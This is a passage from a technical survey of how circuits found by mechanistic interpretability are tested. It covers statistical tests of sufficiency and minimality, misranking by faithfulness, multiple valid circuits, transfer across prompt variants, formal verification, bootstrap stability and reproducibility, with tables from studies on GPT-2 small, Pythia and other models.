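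Each rerun repeats the selection, so selection improves the null scores as much as the real one. With $B$ reruns, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 reruns can give a $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the real score. At the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues measured on IOI, 20 reruns would take about seven minutes with EAP but more than 100 hours with ACDC.

The choice of null model determines what a low $p$ means. Randomising every weight tests whether the score depends on training at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether it depends on anything beyond the embeddings. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, the second kind of null scored high. Probes could predict a place's location from its name with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 using the embeddings alone, and 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly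 better than that, so training the later layers had added some geographical structure.

Random weights are harder to use as a null for circuits than for probes. A random network has no preference between "Mary" and "John" on average, so the denominator of normalised faithfulness would be close to zero. KL divergence avoids this problem only if the random network's output differs noticeably between clean and corrupted prompts. The researcher should therefore report the unnormalised scores too. The paper also suggests a partially trained checkpoint as a null, which may be more informative because its outputs are less arbitrary.

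Shuffling the labels takes less work, since it doesn't change the model. For IOI, the researcher randomly chooses which of the two names counts as correct in each prompt, then reruns the search. Any circuit it finds can only have fitted chance patterns in the search prompts, so its logit difference on new prompts should be about zero. A search that minimises KL divergence doesn't use labels, so the researcher would have to shuffle the full model's outputs between prompts instead.

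### The hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five statistical tests and applied them to published circuits. Two of the circuits come from Tracr models, whose mechanisms are known exactly. The others are the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits, and an induction circuit from a two-layer attention-only model.

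Their sufficiency test compares the candidate $C$ with random circuits $R$, which they build from random paths. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between a circuit's score and the full model's, so that lower is better. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \Pr\nolimits_R\big(D(C) < D(R)\big) \le 0.9$$

The null hypothesis is that the candidate is closer to the model than at most 90% of random circuits. The test statistic is the number of random circuits the candidate beats, out of 100. If the true proportion were exactly 90%, this number would follow a binomial distribution, and the candidate would beat 95 or more nearly 6% of the time and 96 or more about 2% of the time. A candidate therefore needs to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. With fewer than 29 random circuits, a candidate could not pass even by beating all of them.

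The partial necessity test is similar, but it ablates the candidate and the random circuits and compares the damage. The other three tests are stricter and have no random circuits as opponents:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. It fails if the data show that the proportion lies outside 40–60%.
- **Independence.** After someone ablates the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's. The test measures the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffles one set many times to see how much would arise by chance.
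- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The circuit fails if any of its edges clearly falls short of beating 90% of these, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

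| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass (see below) |
| Size of random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | Not reported | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| More damaging to ablate than random edges from the complement | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
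| More damaging to ablate than random edges from the whole model | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four circuits from trained models beat much larger random circuits, yet all four fail the equivalence test. The IOI circuit beats random circuits containing 90% of the model, but it outscores the full model on only 24% of prompts, and the other three do so on 3–10%. This confirms that beating random circuits is a weak test, and using larger ones doesn't necessarily make it stronger. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit that keeps each edge with probability 0.9 will keep all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues found that random circuits do as well as the candidate roughly as often as they contain it.

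The strict equivalence and independence tests are easier to pass with a small dataset, because a circuit passes unless the data reveal a discrepancy. The induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, which may have helped that circuit pass the independence test. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often these tests miss a real discrepancy. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass, while one that is always 0.001 logits below would fail. An exact copy would never be above the model, so the researchers couldn't apply the test to the Tracr circuits and counted them as passing by design.

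The minimality result for Docstring is unclear. The main results list a pass, but according to an appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of Docstring's edges are significant. The other two circuits' failures are easier to interpret because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in Greater-Than and a fifth of those in IOI with little effect on faithfulness.

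In the partial necessity tests for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the candidate circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened only when the replacement values came from matched corrupted prompts, not when they were zeros. Presumably, the components left running can push the score further from the full model's score than corrupting every component does. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

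Their software can score hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU, so there is little reason to omit the comparison with random circuits. Passing this comparison is a minimum requirement and doesn't help to choose between two serious candidates.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, an October 2026 study, measured how often comparing two circuits of equal size by faithfulness gives the wrong answer. It used the IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym circuits, plus ten known circuits from InterpBench.

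To make rivals, the researchers removed some of a known circuit's components and added the same number from outside. They replaced either a single component or between 5% and 75% of the circuit, and made up to 30 versions at each level without looking at the scores. They then measured two things for each version:

- Faithfulness $F$ is the negative of the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
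- Held-out behaviour $Q$ is the share of answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts, always under resample ablation. For Greater-Than, it is the share of answers that are later years.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$. The table shows the percentage of pairs that are misranked and, in brackets, the average difference in $Q$ within those pairs, in percentage points. The lower rows compare circuits that discovery methods produced for the same four tasks, with 30 runs per method and task. Edge-SP learns a mask over edges, much as Edge Pruning does.

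| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Edited, ten InterpBench models | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
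| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

For the edited Greater-Than circuits under zero ablation, comparing faithfulness identified the better circuit less than half the time. In one InterpBench model, zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 61 points on average. Changing the metric doesn't solve the problem. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the four tasks.

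The figures for resample ablation make the problem look worse than it is, because a pair counts as misranked even if its circuits are almost tied on $Q$. For edited circuits on the four tasks, the median difference in $Q$ within a misranked pair was 1 percentage point, or one of the 100 prompts used to measure $Q$. Many of these pairs might swap places on another 100 prompts. Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs (12%) differed by 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, 10,607 of 16,234 (65%) did, which is too many for sampling noise to plausibly explain.

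A more basic objection is that $Q$ itself comes from an ablation test, so the Greater-Than result could mean that zero and resample ablation disagree, without showing which is right. There may be no general answer, since Miller and colleagues' Tracr experiments showed that the correct circuit depends on the ablation. For example, zero ablation removes the cue that a two-digit number comes next, so a circuit with the components that supply this cue might correctly score higher.

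The researchers defend $Q$ on the grounds that it gives sensible scores to circuits they already trust. The known InterpBench circuits score 97–100%, and the published IOI circuit scores 99%. Replacing 75% of the IOI circuit's edges lowers $Q$ to 48% on average, about what guessing between two names would give. The defence is weaker for Docstring, where the published circuit matches the model on only 34% of answers. The researchers also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism. A misranking therefore means that $Q$ failed to identify the circuit with the better behaviour, which may not be the one with the truer mechanism.

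Given this objection, the mean and zero columns of the table mostly show how much rankings depend on the ablation. The resample column better shows how often a low KL divergence goes with worse agreement, because $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of ablation there. Someone choosing between rival circuits should compute both measures on held-out prompts and treat small differences as ties.

### Context distortion

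The researchers attribute misranking to context distortion, in which replacement values change the inputs to the circuit's own components, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. These abnormal inputs can affect two circuits differently, and the less disrupted circuit gets the higher score, even if the other is closer to what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed by at least 0.5 points in $Q$ and were misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. Half of the pairs came from resample ablation, and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. For each pair, they did the following:

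1. Run the full model on each prompt and store its real signals.
2. Group the edges outside the circuits by the component they lead into, and pick some of these groups at random.
3. Rerun both circuits with the real signals on the selected edges, wherever a circuit excludes them, and the original replacement values on the rest.
4. Check whether the better circuit now has the lower KL divergence on the validation prompts. If so, check the same selection on the held-out prompts.

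They tried up to ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring 80% of the groups worked in 92 cases, which isn't surprising because both circuits are then close to the full model. Restoring about 5% still worked in 60 cases, typically by giving a single component the real signals on 17 edges.

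This supports the claim that replacement values influence which circuit wins, but the figure of 96 overstates the strength of the evidence. With 50 attempts per pair, some selections may reverse a ranking for reasons unrelated to the original mistake. If a random restoration reversed a ranking 10% of the time, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 99.5% of cases. The held-out prompts protect against selections that work only on particular prompts, but not against reversals that arise from making many attempts. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

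Restoration isn't a better faithfulness score either, as the researchers note, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed. Restoration may be more useful for finding missing components. If restoring one component's inputs changes the result, the components that normally supply those inputs are natural candidates to add to the circuit.

### Many circuits for one function

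More than one circuit may achieve a perfect score. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could try every possibility.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every subnetwork on its own, with all the other nodes and edges removed, and 85 gave the right answer on every validation input. These 85 circuits had 45,543 possible explanations in total, an average of about 536 each. An explanation here is a way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that is consistent with their activations.

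The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, even though the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

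These counts probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. A circuit with one useless extra edge counts as a separate circuit, and a circuit qualifies if it gives the right answer, even if the strength of its output differs from the full model's. Stricter criteria don't remove the problem, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Let components A and B each copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and feed an OR gate. Under zero ablation, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model perfectly. Requiring minimality rules out {A, B} but gives no reason to prefer {A} or {B}, because A and B play the same role in the model. The two nearly disjoint IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found suggest that something similar happens in real language models.

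One response is to demand more than sufficiency. In the example, suppose the researcher sets A to 1 while $X$ is 0. The full model outputs 1, but circuit {B} still outputs 0 because it doesn't include A. Circuit {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only {A, B} matches the full model under every such intervention. Testing more interventions may rule out some perfect circuits and can never add new ones. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring a causal justification for every component left out, and checking an explanation against several independent criteria. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

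The other response is to accept that several circuits can be adequate, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of candidates when the evidence can't distinguish between them. In the example, researchers would report that either A or B is enough.

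The second response is reasonable for a claim of sufficiency, since {A} and {B} can both be sufficient. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model, who would need to find both because disabling A would change nothing as long as B still works.

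## Testing on new prompts and resampled data

A circuit that outperforms other circuits on held-out prompts may still fail when the task is worded differently. Repeating the search with another sample of prompts may also return a different circuit. These problems are separate, since a search could return the same 500 edges every time even if those edges work for only one sentence pattern. It could also return a different circuit every time, all of which work equally well on every pattern. Researchers test whether a circuit generalises by keeping it fixed and changing the prompts, and test whether the search is stable by rerunning it on new samples of prompts.

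### Transfer across prompt variants

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, from May 2026, tests how well circuits transfer between versions of the same task. The researchers used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must name what one box contains. They wrote 32 variants that keep the task but change the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. One IOI variant has three people, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

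For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then scored each circuit on 200 test prompts from variants that differ from its own in one respect. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$ and $D_j$ is the test set of variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = F(C_j, D_j) - F(C_i, D_j)$$

Comparing $C_i$ with $C_j$ makes more sense than comparing it with a perfect score, because even $C_j$, the circuit found on variant $j$, may score only 0.6 on that variant.

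Some shortfall would arise by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor. They drew two bootstrap resamples of a variant's test set, scored that variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the absolute difference. The floor is the 95th percentile of this difference over 2,000 repetitions. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness, with a range from 1.3 to 21.9. A transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. (One variant had a floor of about 122 points because the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, so they excluded it.)

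| Task | Pairs of variants | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions, not even the pair that differs only in which name comes first. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the contents of the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

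The overall totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs. Some variants also change more than the wording. One IOI variant adds a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, so both names occur twice, and GPT-2 small answers only 68.4% of these prompts correctly. The usual circuit is unlikely to transfer perfectly to prompts that are so much harder for the model.

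The noise floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of search prompts. A second search on the same variant might return a circuit that scores several points lower, and this could look like a failure to transfer. It would help to run the search several times per variant and measure how well those circuits transfer to one another. The criterion also penalizes only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots badly on the new variant still passes.

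The 5.6-point median is still a useful guide. If the errors are roughly normal, the 95th percentile of the difference between two such scores is about 2.8 standard errors, so a floor of 5.6 points implies a standard error of about 2 points. With 200 prompts, a difference of 0.05 between two faithfulness scores may therefore be noise.

The researchers also tried grouping prompts by their edge scores before the search, so that each group got its own circuit. For four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two of the seven for random grouping. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than random grouping.

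### Searching for prompts on which a circuit fails

A circuit can do well on average but fail badly on a few ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for these failures by ranking pairs of prompts on the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. In each pair, one prompt is the input and the other supplies the replacement values for the ablation. The main experiments allow any pairing within a task. A less demanding version samples a million pairs matched as in the original datasets.

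Even in the gentler version, the IOI circuit fails on its ten worst prompts, though they look harmless. The full model gives the right name, while the circuit gives, with very high confidence, either the repeated name or a name from the replacement prompt. The Greater-Than circuit does much better, and the most likely answers on its ten worst prompts are all still valid.

When the circuit outputs a name from the replacement prompt, the resampled values are part of the cause, as they were for the sports circuit in Pythia-2.8B. The failure may therefore not occur under mean ablation.

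Finding a prompt on which the circuit fails shows that failures exist, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample. If none of $n$ random prompts fails, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so for 1,000 prompts the bound is about 0.3%. There could still be a rare failure that someone could trigger on purpose.

Knowing how a circuit works can also suggest prompts on which the full model will fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so a second mention of the indirect object should cause errors. Adding one produced the 23% error rate mentioned earlier. When they added a third mention of the subject instead, as a control, the model chose the subject only 0.4% of the time. This supports their explanation, although they admit that someone could have found such simple prompts without the circuit. They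 did not test the circuit itself on these prompts, leaving that to future work, so the experiment provides little evidence about sufficiency.

### Proofs over a region of inputs

Formal verification can show that no failure exists within a specified region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to circuits in small image classifiers. Let $f_G$ be the full network, $f_C$ the circuit and $\alpha$ the fixed replacement values for its complement $\bar{C}$. The circuit is input-robust over a region $Z$ if

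$$\| f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

The region consists of every image within a small distance of some chosen images, and $\delta$ is the largest output difference the researcher will tolerate. A second property, patching robustness, fixes the chosen images and requires the bound to hold for all replacement values $\alpha$ that the network could produce on inputs from a region.

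To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier then tries to prove that the outputs always stay within $\delta$ of each other. For patching robustness, the full network gets a different image and supplies the circuit's replacement values.

They ran a greedy search that drops a component whenever the circuit still passes without it, judged either on sampled inputs or by a proof. The components are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft).

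| Dataset | Size of circuit proved input-robust | Sampling-based circuits that are input-robust | Zero-ablation circuits that are patching-robust | Time to find a proved circuit (inputs / replacement values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 19% | 58% | 10 / 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 | 47% | 46% | 50 / 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 30 | 28% | 38% | 17 / 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 7 | 10% | 57% | 3 / 3 minutes |

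Most circuits that passed on sampled inputs did not satisfy the bound on all nearby inputs, but needed only a few extra components to do so. The sampling-based searches took less than a second.

A proof can also strengthen claims of minimality. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that combines its components with XOR, and a circuit in it with one component that outputs $x_2$ and two that output $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the circuit correctly outputs $x_2$. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves it correct. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore keep all three components, even though two are unnecessary. The researchers prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. They also show that this condition holds when the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust,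 provided the replacement values cover at least the same region as the inputs and any mixture of them is also allowed.

Transformers are harder to verify than networks built from linear pieces, such as those with ReLU activations, for which exact verification works. Attention multiplies activations together and applies a softmax, so a verifier usually has to use approximate bounds, which can become too loose to prove anything after many layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still describes proof and verification methods for circuits as confined to small models.

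*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) narrows the problem to whether an extracted circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program throughout a declared domain, and whether each retained edge is necessary under a stated ablation. If a circuit is small enough, the researchers translate it into a form that an automated solver can check. For circuits that are hard to translate, the solver checks a symbolic explanation instead. A proof about that explanation applies to the circuit only as far as the two agree.

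The meaning of a continuous region is also less clear for language, because nearly all points close to a prompt's embeddings correspond to no text. For a task with a fixed template, testing every prompt may be more useful. With 100 names, 15 IOI templates and two name orders, there are 297,000 prompts for each choice of place and object, few enough to run through GPT-2 small. The result would cover all of those prompts, but only for one fixed set of replacement values.

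### Rerunning the search on resampled prompts

To measure the stability of a search, researchers can bootstrap it. The bootstrap described earlier resampled the test prompts for a fixed circuit, while this one resamples the search prompts and finds a new circuit each time:

1. Draw as many prompts as the search set contains, with replacement.
2. Rerun the whole search on them, including the choice of threshold or circuit size.
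3. Repeat this at least 100 times.
4. Compute the Jaccard index between the edges of every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits), and report the mean and spread.
5. Score every circuit on the same held-out prompts, and report the spread of those scores too.

Méloux and colleagues did this in their 2026 variance study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They used EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also repeated the search on fresh datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks. The third column shows the share of edges that two circuits of equal size with that Jaccard index would have in common. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

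| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Edges in common | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| Fresh dataset | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Bootstrapping changes the circuits most, which is surprising because a fresh dataset shares fewer prompts with the original than a resample does. Duplicate prompts may contribute, because a bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The paraphrasing row omits subject–verb agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

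Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed edge scores exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was typically about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An edge's score can vary widely between prompts and still have a reliable average. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But a search keeps or removes each edge by comparing its average score with a cut-off, and a 5% error is enough to swap edges that lie just above and below it. If many edges have scores near the cut-off, the circuit can change a lot even though no score has changed much.

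Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. If a circuit scores lower, they think researchers should report caveats about its structure. They stress that the number needs wider discussion.

The index depends on circuit size. If two circuits with $k$ edges each differ in a single edge, their Jaccard index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is below 0.8 for any circuit of fewer than nine edges. This affects some of the study's results, because the IOI circuits it lists for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct have 3 to 12 edges. Those circuits also disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they would fail a sufficiency test even if they were stable.

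### Mixed templates and noisy estimates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, from June 2026, traces much of this variation to two causes that researchers can address. One is mixing templates. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A search that averages over both groups must divide its edges between them, so its result can depend on how many prompts of each kind the sample contains.

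They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from edge scores, since circuits with different edges can still work on each other's prompts. Still, it is easy to measure stability within each template before pooling them, which is the practical lesson. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly help, because the overlap between unrelated tasks increased with sparsity, as did the overlap between templates.

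The other cause is noise in the edge scores. The researchers propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which changes one detail of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a^k$ be one coordinate of an edge's activation at step $k$, and $g^k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to it. The scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \, \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

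EAP-IG spreads the activation's total change evenly over the steps, while CEAP uses the change that actually occurs in each step. Here is an invented example with two steps:

| | Activation at each step | Gradients | Real effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Edge 1 has an effect only in the first step, until its activation reaches 1. EAP-IG gives half the weight to the second step, and so ranks edge 1 below edge 2. The researchers prove that CEAP's underlying score always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, and that EAP-IG's does not. In a real model, effects also interact, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

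To compare the methods, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits, one template at a time. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. This is encouraging, but four large samples from a single template are a much easier test than 100 bootstrap resamples of mixed prompts.

The study also confirms that extreme scores on individual prompts mostly occur where the full model's effect is close to zero. On a single prompt, one circuit's faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 when the circuit had 31 edges, but about 80 away from 1 when it had more.

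### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee of stability that works with any search method. They ran the search on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, forming each subset by deleting each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. The certified circuit includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, and excludes it if more than a share $\tau$ reject it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out. They report results with 99.9% confidence. Reusing computations kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

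The guarantee covers any change to the search set of up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The random deletion removes every prompt affected by the $r$ edits with probability at least $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the search then gets the same data as it would without the edits. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If the share started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \ge 1.5 - \tau$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the settings for the image experiments, $r$ is 1.

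According to the paper's theorem, the decision itself cannot change, but this argument supports only a weaker claim. Suppose a search selects an edge unless one misleading prompt is present. Without that prompt, the edge gets every vote. If a single edit adds the prompt, the edge gets votes only from the 60% of runs that delete the prompt, so a second certification at $\tau = 0.95$ would abstain. A safer reading of the guarantee is that a certified component keeps a majority of the votes.

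The guarantee also covers much smaller changes to the prompt set than bootstrapping makes. A bootstrap resample of 1,000 prompts leaves out about 368 of them, while the largest radius that Anani and colleagues report is 59. According to the formula, that radius requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run, which is practical only with a large search set. The guarantee concerns which components the method selects, so the researcher still has to test whether they are sufficient.

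In GPT-2 small, certification made circuits smaller. For IOI, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, where EAP-IG alone needed 30%. For Greater-Than, it needed 1% instead of 4%. The image results are harder to interpret as evidence of sufficiency. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Each circuit was for one class and was scored only on images of that class, so a circuit that gave the same answer for every image could get a perfect score.

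### Different edges, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the Pythia sequence-copying study mentioned earlier, argues that low overlap between circuits matters less if they all do the same thing. For each band of token frequency, Makou and colleagues searched for circuits three times, using new prompts each time.

Circuits from different draws of the same band had a mean Jaccard index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model, so no model would reach the proposed minimum of 0.8. But when the researchers tested a circuit on prompts from another draw of the same band, its accuracy averaged 99–102% of its accuracy on its own draw. Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, had the lowest overlap, though its circuits transferred just as well.

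They also measured how much the edges specific to one band help on other bands. They added these edges to a core shared by all bands, then divided the average accuracy gain on other bands by the gain on the edges' own band. A ratio of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere, and 0 means they help only on their own band. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer.

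| Circuits compared | Mean Jaccard index | Gain on the other condition, relative to the edges' own |
|---|---|---|
| Different frequency bands | 0.37–0.76 | 81–97% |
| Copying and recall | 0.21 | −6% |

For the two-rule task, repeated searches under the same rule gave a Jaccard index of 0.79, and those circuits transferred almost perfectly. So a comparison needs both the overlap between circuits from repeated searches on one condition and the performance of each circuit on the other condition's prompts. The researcher should also ablate individual edges in this test. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the selected components, the shared core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between circuits.

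Transfer alone doesn't show that two circuits use the same mechanism. Copying and recall give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one was bound to fail on the other. But two different mechanisms that compute the same answer would pass the transfer test. Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands, and the model's answer followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. However, they measured this at the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in two of those models. By then the residual stream mostly contains the answer, so swapping it shows little about how the model computed it.

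Makou and colleagues used a better check for separate mechanisms on the two-rule models before searching for circuits. Ablating the attention heads in layers 1–3 disrupted copying but not recall, while ablating the MLPs in those layers disrupted recall but not copying. For two circuits found on different prompt variants, a researcher could ablate the edges unique to each circuit in the full model and measure the damage on both variants. If each ablation mainly harms the variant that its circuit came from, the model probably uses a different mechanism for each variant. If both ablations damage both variants similarly, the differences between the circuits more likely come from the search. If neither ablation does much damage, the researcher should ablate both sets of edges together, because each may be a backup for the other.

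## Reporting the test so that others can repeat it

Published figures for how well GPT-2 small does IOI differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that it scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives 57% for the same comparison, concludes that the model can't do the task, and studies larger models instead. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7%, possibly with a different definition of a correct answer. All three papers use the same names for the task and the model, so the figures presumably differ because of details such as the prompts or their tokenization.

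### Three ways to repeat a test

| | What the second researcher uses | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | The original code, prompts and model | The reported numbers came from this code |
| Rebuild the test | Only the written report | The report includes every detail that matters |
| Test the claim anew | New prompts, a new ablation or a new model | The claim does not depend on the original choices |

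Researchers use "replication" and "reproduction" inconsistently. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call a repeat of exactly the same study a replication and a repeat under varied conditions a reproduction. Others use "reproducible" for code that gives the same numbers when rerun. Describing what the second researcher did is clearer than relying on these terms.

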